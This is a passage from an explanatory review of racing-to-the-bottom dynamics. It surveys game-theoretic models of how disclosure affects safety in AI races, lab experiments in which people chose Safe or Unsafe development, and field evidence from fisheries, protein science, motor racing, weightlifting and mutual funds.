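If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team also knows that it will probably lose unless it takes risks. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of

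s = x / (en − e + 1)

which here is half its capability. The strongest possible team is fully safe, and a team with a capability of 0.5 has a safety level of only 0.25. The stronger team always wins, and its average capability is 4/3. The winner's average safety is therefore 2/3, which leaves a 33% chance of disaster.

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning at that level would be worth s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard holds back only if the second figure is at least as large, so the highest safety level that the leader can afford is

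s = Δ / e

and it can choose full safety if its lead is at least e. In the example, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The lead is below 1 in three races out of four, and those races end in disaster 56% of the time on average.

When capability matters more, the risk of disaster falls whether the teams' capabilities are private or public, but the ratio between the two risks grows. At m = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% if each team knows only its own capability and 9.7%, about seven times as high, if both capabilities are public. With private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires both teams to be weak. With public knowledge, the winner can be dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

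In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy can be riskier than openness. When e is 0.5 and m is 1, public knowledge of capabilities gives a lower risk than private knowledge, as the table in the previous section showed. Ignorance of every capability, including one's own, is never more dangerous than public or private knowledge, but a real competitor can't easily choose it.

### When luck also affects who wins

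In those two cases, the most capable team is certain to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept the other main features for a race between two states but replaced the certain win with the logit formula, in which k measures decisiveness. A small advantage then improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

Consider two states of equal capability that know they are equal. If one cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by kd/4, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. The cut also has an expected cost of d/2, because the state would have won half the time anyway. The gain and the cost are equal when

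s = 2 / (ke)

If k·e is 2 or less, the states choose full safety even though they are level. As k grows without limit, their safety falls to zero.

The next table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.9 and both states know the size of the lead. A lead of 1 equals the difference between no safety and full safety.

| Decisiveness (k) | No lead | Lead of 0.5 | Lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
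| 5 | 56% | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 54% | 4% |

Disclosure can therefore reveal a wide gap, which lowers the risk in a decisive race, or a narrow one, which raises it. In the first row, a narrow gap does no harm because cutting safety barely changes the odds of winning. The small risk there comes from laggards that cut some safety and occasionally win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues averaged the risk over all possible gaps. With e at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.44, private knowledge is more dangerous than public knowledge when k is below about 6, and less dangerous above that. At k = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. The ranking changes because, as k falls and luck matters more, level rivals quickly become careful, while a state that knows only that it is weak responds more slowly. Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

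Their second correction is to count the loser's safety as well as the winner's. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's, but a loser may also run dangerous tests. Suppose that nobody knows any state's capability, that e = 1 and m = 2, and that the most capable state always wins. If the winner's and the loser's choices contribute equally to the danger, the equilibrium safety level falls from 1 to 0.5. This is because each state now controls only half of the danger to its own victory, and at e = 1 it doesn't care whether its carelessness turns a rival's victory into a disaster.

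Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects of information with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed the United States was far behind. It built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have slowed that race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed that the Soviet Union was a close rival, and the United States sped up its own satellite program.

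These cases show how beliefs about a gap can change effort, but they are weak evidence about safety, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model and building more missiles is not the same as cutting precautions. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### Hidden progress in a race that lasts

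All the information in these one-shot models is about capability, so competitors can use it to decide how hard to compete but not to enforce restraint. In a longer race, a firm can slow down on the condition that its rival does too, but to do that it needs to know what the rival is doing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case in which each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys the result, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum development speed, a lag of four years allows a hidden lead equal to two years of development at full speed. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't remove the lead.

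The next table shows the longest lag at which both firms can keep pacing, with the same illustrative values for profits, discounting and safety progress as before.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing can't last at any lag |
| 6% a year | 2.1 years |
| 7% a year | 4.7 years |
| 9% a year | 14 years |
| 10% a year or more | Any lag |

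In the middle rows, the threat of a future race deters the firms from racing, and a long lag weakens that threat. When the hazard is 10% or more, a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never found out it had raced. But for every lag and every hazard, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, so openness makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal progress before deploying it, for example by admitting an outside evaluator.

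Delay also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, where stopping is permanent. Suppose each firm knows the other is rational. In the stationary case, with the earlier values and a hazard of 25% a year, racing forever is worth 3.3 times a firm's current annual profit. Stopping first is worth 5.1 times that profit if the rival takes a year on average to notice, but only 2.8 times if it takes ten years. When the average delay is longer than five years, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops.

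More openness does not always help, even here. If a firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, faster detection reduces what the firm loses by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that this incentive to wait can eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, but that even faster detection restores it.

The risk also depends on what competitors disclose. Stafford and colleagues point out that technical details can make a harmless competitor dangerous by showing it how to catch up. Records of whether each competitor is keeping to an agreed pace carry less of that risk and are more useful for enforcing restraint. Complete secrecy blocks both kinds of disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams might keep knowledge of their capabilities secret, but acknowledged that this can prevent the trust needed for an agreement to slow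 down.

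## How do people behave in experimental races?

The models assume that competitors can work out their best choice and will act on it. Experiments can test whether people do this, because the experimenter controls the prize, the danger and what each person knows, and pays participants according to the outcome. Most of these experiments include either an exclusive prize or a shared loss, but not both.

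### A race between Safe and Unsafe development

The experiment that most resembles the models of dangerous races is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Pairs of people played online, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds.

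The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players won 50 each. Unsafe development also earned more in each round, whatever the rival did.

| A player's choice | Points that round if the rival chooses Safe | Points that round if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. A loser faced no setback and kept the points from each round.

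A half-step lead was enough to win the whole prize, so the contest was as decisive as possible. The next table shows what players could expect if they made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5.4 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

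When the maximum setback risk is 60% or 90%, two players who both stay safe earn far more than two who both take risks. But a player who always chooses Safe is easy to exploit. In a nine-round race, a rival who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times finishes half a step ahead. Even at a maximum of 90%, the rival has only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points, instead of 59 from always choosing Safe.

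A player can also earn more by losing on purpose. Suppose the maximum is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe. A player who chooses Safe once and then Unsafe finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback and expects to keep about 17 points, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival in every round. Losing would not protect the player from a shared disaster.

Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last choice, or start with Unsafe and then copy. At 10% and 60% risk, the equilibrium strategies are to always choose Unsafe and to start with Unsafe and then copy. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start with Safe and then copy. If players followed the equilibrium strategies, Unsafe choices would be nearly universal in the two lower-risk conditions and would almost disappear in the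 highest.

### What the participants did

The participants' choices were far from that pattern. The main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions, all from the second round onward. On average, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%.

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, so that they could not choose their hypotheses after seeing the results. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference, even though a winner who chose Unsafe in 56% of rounds had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything at 60% and about an even chance at 90%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect how they played the race. Each participant first chose one of six paid gambles, ranging from a sure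 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but that choice did not predict how often the person chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% condition after noticing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. A direct comparison shows significantly more Unsafe play at 10% than at the higher levels, but the difference is not significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups were also quite different, with South Africans making up 69% of participants in the 10% condition and 23% in the 60% condition. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond even to very large changes in private risk.

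A revised model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which successful strategies spread through a population, roughly reproduces these results, but only with a lot of random switching and a weak tendency to copy strategies that earn more. This may describe people who are new to a complicated game fairly well, but most race models assume much more careful calculation.

### Do people follow an unsafe rival?

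When the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had chosen Unsafe. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have had about a 65% chance. The p-value means that if there were no real association, one at least this strong would appear by luck in only about two of every thousand studies.

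This resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described, in which each team relaxes its precautions in response to the others. But copying can also support restraint. Two players who start with Safe and then copy each other will stay safe for the whole race, and each will know that choosing Unsafe would lead the other to do the same.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), enough to lower a 50% chance to 43%. This fits the theory that players take more risks when behind than when ahead, but the result is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice.

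The association also reverses after a player's own Unsafe choice, when a larger lead went with slightly more Unsafe play. A single estimate for all situations also links a lead to slightly more Unsafe play, but the link is not statistically significant. Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so reckless people tend to become leaders. Because the experiment did not assign leads at random, it does not separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that put a player there.

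The same problem affects the result about copying. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows each pair to have its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to only 57%. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that were prone to Unsafe play from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han present these results as associations rather than proof of cause and effect.

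A more basic limit is that the risk was private, so the experiment cannot show whether people neglect a danger they share with others. Every pair also competed for the same exclusive prize. Without a comparison group that had a smaller prize or no rival, the results don't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

Language models have played the same race, and their behavior differed far more than any theory of the race would suggest. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, tested seven models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Each model kept to a narrow range of behavior, while people varied widely. Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points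 in the models tested this way. The models may also not have understood the game well. In a separate check, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The findings are evidence about how certain models respond to certain instructions, but they provide little evidence about how people or companies behave in a race.

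### Does a winner-take-all prize make people take more risks?

Tournament experiments can test this more directly, because they vary how people are paid. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012), in *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, gave 280 Norwegian students 100 units of play money in each of nine rounds. Students could bet any part of it on a lottery. They had a one-in-three chance of keeping their bet and winning 2.5 times as much on top, and otherwise they lost the bet. Betting all 100 units therefore left a student with about 117 units on average, but with nothing two times out of three.

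Some students received money in proportion to their own final total. Others competed in groups of three for a single prize of 600 kroner (about $108), plus a small fee for taking part. Average pay was about the same under both arrangements. Some students placed a bet and saw the result every round, while others chose one bet for three rounds at a time.

| How often students bet and saw results | Average bet when paid for their own total | Average bet when only the winner got the prize |
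|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49.2 | 59.9 |
| Every three rounds | 59.1 | 54.7 |

The exclusive prize increased risk-taking when students saw results every round, but not when they saw them every three rounds. Seeing results more often made students more cautious when they were paid for their own results and somewhat bolder when they were competing. The published version, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2014), describes the increased boldness only as a tendency.

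One possible reason is that students disliked seeing themselves behind. With news every round, trailing students bet 68.2 on average and leaders bet 47.2. With news every three rounds, trailing students bet significantly more than leaders only in the last three rounds, when they had no later chance to catch up. This is better evidence that laggards gamble than the race experiment provides, because who was behind depended heavily on luck in the lottery. It is still imperfect, since students who bet more were also more likely to end up far ahead or far behind.

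Taking risks can be a sensible response to an exclusive prize for a competitor that is behind. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a tournament in which taking risks was never sensible. In each of 15 rounds, each of 192 students started with 100 units and could bet on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of success. A successful bet usually paid four times the stake. The student with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

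The best choice here is to bet nothing, even though betting seems natural. Suppose a student's three rivals all bet. If the student bets nothing, they win whenever all three rivals lose their lotteries, which happens 51% of the time. If they bet more than everyone else, they win only when their own lottery succeeds, which happens 20% of the time. If all four bet nothing, each has a 25% chance of winning. No student can do better by betting, whatever the rivals do and however much the student enjoys risk.

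| Tournament | Average bet | Share of bets that were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, no news about the winner | 17.8 | 63% |
| Four students, no news about the winner | 36.7 | 28% |
| Four students, told the winner's total | 50.5 | 20% |

Betting nothing was the best strategy in every version, yet the average bet nearly tripled as the number of rivals grew and students learned how the winner had done. Learning the winner's total seems to have misled many of them. A high winning total usually comes from a lucky bet, and the total alone doesn't show how many other bets failed. After a winner finished with a high total, the other students bet more in the following rounds.

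Some students did learn to bet nothing. By the last round, 75% of students with one rival did so, compared with 34% of students with three rivals and news about the winner. But in the latter group, students who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

Confusion could explain part of this, since the best choice is easier to see with one rival than with three. The most obvious misunderstanding would be trying to earn as many units as possible instead of trying to win the prize. If students had made that mistake, they should have bet much more when a successful lottery paid ten times the stake instead of four, but their average bet was almost the same, at 52.1. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires taking risks.

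If people in real races follow the same rule, models with perfectly rational competitors will understate the danger. Extra rivals could also have a different effect than in Polborn's model, where adding players beyond two makes the race safer. However, the students faced no disaster and the prizes were small, and people may think harder about a choice that could ruin them.

Other tournament experiments fit the theory better. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied pairs of people who each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. In theory, their choices should depend on the size of any lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed and fail together. Participants mostly behaved as predicted.

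In the example of a laggard one unit behind, the leader's best choice depends on whether the rivals share the same luck. If only the laggard uses the risky method, it wins 31% of the time. If the leader also switches and the two have separate luck, the final gap becomes even less predictable and the laggard wins 36% of the time, so the leader should stay with the steady method. But if both risky methods succeed or fail together, a leader that copies the laggard cancels out the gamble, and the laggard's chance falls back to 2.3%. Two rivals could therefore both have a reason to use the same untested technology, one to catch up and the other to protect its lead.

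People also tend to compete too hard when the only cost is money. In laboratory versions of the Tullock contest, participants commonly spend more than the Nash equilibrium, as Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta document in their survey of contest experiments. In the earlier example with two rivals and a prize of 100, each rival's expected net gain would fall from 25 to 10 if both spent 40 instead of the equilibrium 25. Proposed explanations include mistakes and the pleasure of winning. A competitor that enjoys winning for its own sake acts as if the prize were larger, and in most race models a larger prize makes it accept more danger.

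### When everyone shares the loss

Another set of experiments has a shared risk of disaster but no prize for coming first. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published one modelled on the problem of preventing dangerous climate change. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, all six risked losing all of it, including those who had paid their share.

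An equal split would cost each student €20 and leave each with €20. The table compares this with what they could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Expected money per student if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, paying into the fund left students worse off on average than doing nothing, and at 50% it left them no better off. Higher risk helped groups cooperate, but even at 90%, when students had a strong joint interest in reaching the target, half the groups failed. The 90% case is the trust dilemma described earlier, because paying makes sense only for a student who expects the others to pay enough.

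These students responded to the size of the danger much more clearly than the players in the Safe and Unsafe race did. The designs differ in too many ways to say why, but one reason may be that a group could eliminate the danger by reaching a known target, while a player who chose Safe in the race risked losing the whole prize to a rival.

Knowing the target matters a great deal. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg compared groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a disaster with groups that knew only a range. Most groups that knew the exact amount avoided the disaster, but when only a range was known, contributions collapsed and nearly all groups failed. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference.

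The incentives help explain this. Suppose a group needs 150 units and has collected 149. If everyone knows the target, one more unit removes the danger entirely. If the target could be any number from 100 to 200, the same unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so each member has much less reason to contribute it. Polborn's model also has an unknown threshold, and it adds the temptation of a prize. The results suggest that restraint would be harder there than in a race where everyone agreed on the point at which the technology becomes dangerous.

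None of these experiments combines an exclusive prize with a disaster that strikes every competitor, so none tests the whole central claim about dangerous races. Fernández Domingos and Han note that direct evidence on risk-taking in technology races "remains limited". Their design could test the whole claim if a setback wiped out both players' earnings. An experimenter could also separate the effect of the exclusive prize from that of the shared risk by comparing pairs in which the winner takes all 100 points with pairs who split them equally.

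That change alone would produce only a small risk externality. In the current game, a player who always chooses Safe and loses to an Unsafe rival expects to keep just 5.4 points, so a shared setback would take almost nothing from the loser. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues, enmity would be close to 1. The loser would need more to lose, such as 50 points that each player keeps unless there is a disaster. The experiment could then test whether a winner holds back to protect a rival's 50 points as well as its own.

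## What do rivalries in sport, science, finance and fishing show?

Field studies follow people whose careers, and sometimes lives, depend on a contest. Researchers can't choose the prize or the danger as they can in a laboratory, so it is harder to tell what caused the behavior. But governments occasionally change the prize and leave most other things alone, as American regulators did when they ended several races for fish.

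### When boats stopped racing for fish

Many fisheries have had a common quota, under which a regulator limits the fleet's total catch and closes the season when the boats reach the limit. No boat owns a share of the quota, so each fish goes to whoever catches it first. Individual fishing quotas, or catch shares, instead give each boat the right to a fixed share of the total, which it can catch at any time during a much longer season.

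Suppose 100 boats share a quota of 900 tonnes and each catches one tonne a day. The season lasts nine days, and each boat lands 9 tonnes. A skipper who sits out a one-day storm lands only about 8 tonnes, and the other boats take the rest. If every boat sat it out, the season would last a day longer and nobody would lose any fish. The skipper who waits alone therefore loses fish through business stealing by the others. With individual shares of the quota, the skipper can catch the ninth tonne on a calmer day.

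Every boat in this race catches some fish, so it is not winner-take-all. But each extra fish goes to only one boat, and in Polborn's model, competing for shares of a prize creates the same incentives as competing for the whole prize.

The West Coast sablefish fishery went through this change. Its season grew from nine days in 1994 to seven months once individual shares were introduced in 2001, according to the California broadcaster KQED. Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, found that the rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79%. The rate of safety incidents that the Coast Guard reported for the fishery fell by 87%, according to *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016), by NOAA Fisheries, the federal fisheries agency. The 87% figure is a before-and-after comparison, so better equipment and training may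 explain part of the drop.

*A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) studied eight American fisheries that had adopted individual shares. It compared most of them with a similar fishery whose rules had not suddenly changed, to separate the effect of the shares from any general trend toward safer fishing. The two Alaskan crab fisheries had no suitable comparison. The table combines two overlapping fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico.

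| Fishery | Days open a year before | Days open a year with shares | Change in the rate of high-wind trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast sablefish | 8 | 214 | Down about 40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 | 229 | Down about 44% |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 | 93 | No significant change |
| Gulf red snapper; grouper and tilefish | 99; 365 | 365; 365 | Down about 35% |
| Atlantic scallops | 365 | 365 | Down about 24% |
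| West Coast Pacific whiting | 161 | 199 | No significant change |
| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 | 365 | Up more than 50% |

For sablefish, the new estimate is about half the earlier one, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The sablefish fishery also allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same boats fished under both systems in each of the six years before the full reform. They fished first in a short race, then in a second season in which every boat had its own catch limit. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimate that the second system cut the rate of high-wind trips by about 70%. By then, most boats had only enough quota left for one or two trips, so they lost especially little by waiting for good weather.

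The groundfish trawlers are the most surprising case, but they had not been racing for groundfish before the reform. Catch limits for each two-month period already spread their fishing over the year, and may have made them spend more days at sea than they wanted. Many of these boats also fish for crab, shrimp and salmon, where they have no secure shares. Once rivals could no longer take their groundfish, the boats could spend more time competing for the other species and fish for groundfish around that.

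Whiting and king crab boats had deadlines set by other fisheries, since many whiting boats leave for Alaska to catch pollock and king crab boats want to finish before they start on snow crab. Pfeiffer and colleagues proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and eight fisheries are too few to test them. The groundfish estimate is less reliable than most because the trawlers and the comparison boats were not following similar trends before the reform.

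The reforms also reduced the number of boats, from 152 to 91 in the sablefish fishery. If the most reckless skippers were the ones who left, the fleet could have become safer without anyone changing their behavior. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the boats that fished both before and after the reforms. In most of the fisheries, the results did not differ significantly.

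They also estimated how much extra revenue a crew needed to expect before it would set out on a windy day. For scallop boats, the figure was about $2,300 when the fishery was open to all. It fell to $1,500 during a two-year transition, when the fishery closed each quarter if the fleet reached a limit, and rose to $6,000 with individual shares. Crews were thus most willing to accept the danger during the transition, when staying in port for a day could mean permanently losing part of their catch.

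That danger fell mainly on the crews taking the risks. When a boat sank, its rivals were unharmed and had more fish left to catch. The reform is therefore good evidence that racing for a prize makes people accept private risks, and that they accept fewer once rivals can no longer take it from them.

### Hurried science

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and they compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model how long a scientist works on a project before publishing. Working longer improves the result but gives rivals more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush them the most.

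Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures that includes objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can show. They measured how promising each project was by predicting its later citations from facts that scientists knew before they started, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

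The more promising projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, that drop would move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

Hill and Stein's results hardly changed when they adjusted for measures of complexity to account for the possibility that promising proteins are harder to solve. They then looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive federal funding to solve a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'.

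Hill and Stein found that quality fell more steeply with promise in ordinary laboratories than in structural-genomics groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the fall should be equally steep in both. Suppose, for illustration, that promising proteins scored 10 points lower than unpromising ones in ordinary laboratories, but only 4 points lower in structural-genomics groups. Difficulty could then explain 4 of the 10 points, and competition would be the likely cause of the other 6.

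This method assumes that the extra difficulty of promising proteins is the same for both groups. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment with researchers from several fields, in which they randomly varied how promising or competitive a project seemed. Researchers expected promising projects to attract more competition, and they reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. Survey answers are weaker evidence than data on actual work, but random assignment rules out difficulty as the explanation.

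In science, the prize for being first is smaller than one might expect. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication receive 21% fewer citations than the winners and are less likely to publish in top journals. In an earlier draft, Hill and Stein (2023) reported that losing a race made a team only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and wrote that the contests "are not winner-take-all".

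Scientists fear losing more than these numbers justify, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, which describes the analysis of more than 1,600 races. Competitors respond to the prize gap they believe exists, so exaggerated fears can make them rush even when the loser keeps most of the reward. The rational teams of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, know exactly what they stand to lose. Scientists might rush less if they knew how well losing teams do.

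A hurried laboratory bears only part of the harm. Other scientists must work with the poor structure or replace it, which usually means running a new experiment. This later work recovers most of the missing quality, so the main long-term harm is the repeated effort. Assuming about $120,000 per replication, Hill and Stein estimate that this effort has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, or roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. A wider range of cost assumptions gives $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

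One research team's haste harms rivals and later researchers, which is closer to a risk externality than anything in the fishing studies. But the comparison with structural-genomics groups can't separate that externality from business stealing, because those groups differ in two ways that could each make them more careful. They have less reason to beat anyone, and they have a mission to make other people's discoveries easier.

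### Prize gaps and places in the ranking

Motor racing puts rivals in more immediate danger, since one driver's crash can injure others. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, studied 28 of the 29 races in the 1990 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car championship. They measured the prize gap as the difference between the average winnings of the top 20 drivers and those of the rest, about $11,400 in a typical race. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, in which drivers must slow down and may not pass while workers clear the track.

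Overall, races with larger prize gaps did not have more caution laps. Becker and Huselid then split the races at a gap of about $14,200, one standard deviation above the average. Above that point, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps, an increase of more than 10%, and below it with about 5.5 fewer.

The evidence for the increase is weak. All but three races had gaps of $8,000 to $13,000, so the result above $14,200 depends on three races at most, and it is significant only at the 10% level. Becker and Huselid also left out the Daytona race, which had by far the largest purse, and the link between prizes and caution laps is considerably weaker with Daytona included. They ask readers to treat these results very cautiously.

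Larger prize gaps improved drivers' performance, but the benefit almost disappeared once the gap was above average. If the increase in accidents is real, the largest gaps made racing more dangerous without improving driving much. Promoters may not mind. Becker and Huselid note that the excitement that attracts spectators often includes accidents that lead to caution laps.

A competitor's place in the ranking, as well as the size of the prize, can affect how much risk they take. Weightlifting shows this unusually clearly because lifters must announce each weight before they try it, so researchers can see both how much risk an athlete chose and whether the lift succeeded. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analyzes 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European championships from 1990 to 2006.

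Each weightlifter has six attempts, and only successful lifts count. Attempting a heavier weight offers a larger gain but a higher chance of failure. Athletes in sixth place announced weights 1.8 kg heavier than athletes in first place, which is half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Athletes further down the ranking were more cautious, and those below 17th place took no more risk than the leaders. This fits the theory that competitors who are behind gamble most when they still have some chance of catching up.

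An athlete may be in sixth place because an ambitious lift has just failed, so rank is not random. Genakos and Pagliero reduced this problem by comparing the same athlete at different ranks, in some analyses within a single competition. They also found that athletes were at least 10% more likely to succeed with a given weight when in sixth place than when leading, probably because leaders feel more pressure. A race can therefore cause leaders to make mistakes, as well as encouraging those behind to take risks.

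Other professionals have not behaved this way. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* describes a natural experiment with professional teams and clear incentives, and its results did not support the prediction that teams would take more risks when behind.

The best-known evidence from finance concerns mutual funds, which compete for new investors partly through their place in yearly rankings. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and Chevalier and Ellison (1997), which found that funds with relatively poor results at midyear became more volatile afterward. Genakos and Pagliero point out that such studies infer risk-taking from how much results vary. That makes it harder to tell a deliberate gamble from a change in the market for shares the fund already held.

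An athlete who fails a lift loses a place, but a fund manager gambles mostly with other people's money. Suppose a manager earns a yearly fee of 1% on a $100 million fund. If a gamble loses 10% of the fund, the investors lose $10 million and the manager loses $100,000 a year in fees. If it succeeds and attracts another $100 million, the yearly fee rises by more than $1 million. The investors bear nearly all the risk, although they are not competing with anyone. Rival funds lose nothing if the gamble fails, and may gain the customers who leave.

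### From private risks to shared ones

None of these studies includes a sudden disaster that would hit every competitor. But a self-interested competitor counts only its own expected loss, so a skipper who accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of sinking for an extra tonne of fish should accept the same chance of the whole fleet sinking.

Real skippers are not purely self-interested, so most would probably be more careful if a mistake could drown everyone they knew. The field studies can't show how much more careful they would be, because they rarely compare private and shared dangers of the same size.

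People may also be less careful with a shared danger because, as shown earlier, holding back may not prevent it if a rival goes ahead. Suppose sailing in a storm brings in fish worth 3 but carries an expected loss of 5. A skipper would stay in port if the danger were private, but would sail if it were shared and a rival was going to create all of it anyway.

A shared disaster also does less damage to a competitor's rank than a private accident does. A driver who crashes alone loses places to rivals, but an accident that ended the season for everyone would leave the standings unchanged. Competitors who care mainly about beating each other (those with high enmity) therefore have less to fear from a shared disaster. For these reasons, studies of private risk may understate how much shared danger competitors would accept.

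Fishing crews do share one risk, which is that if the fleet catches too much, fewer fish remain for everyone. Many American regulators introduced fleet-wide limits in the 1990s because important stocks were declining. The declines are consistent with each crew ignoring the harm it did to the others, although fish stocks also change for natural reasons.

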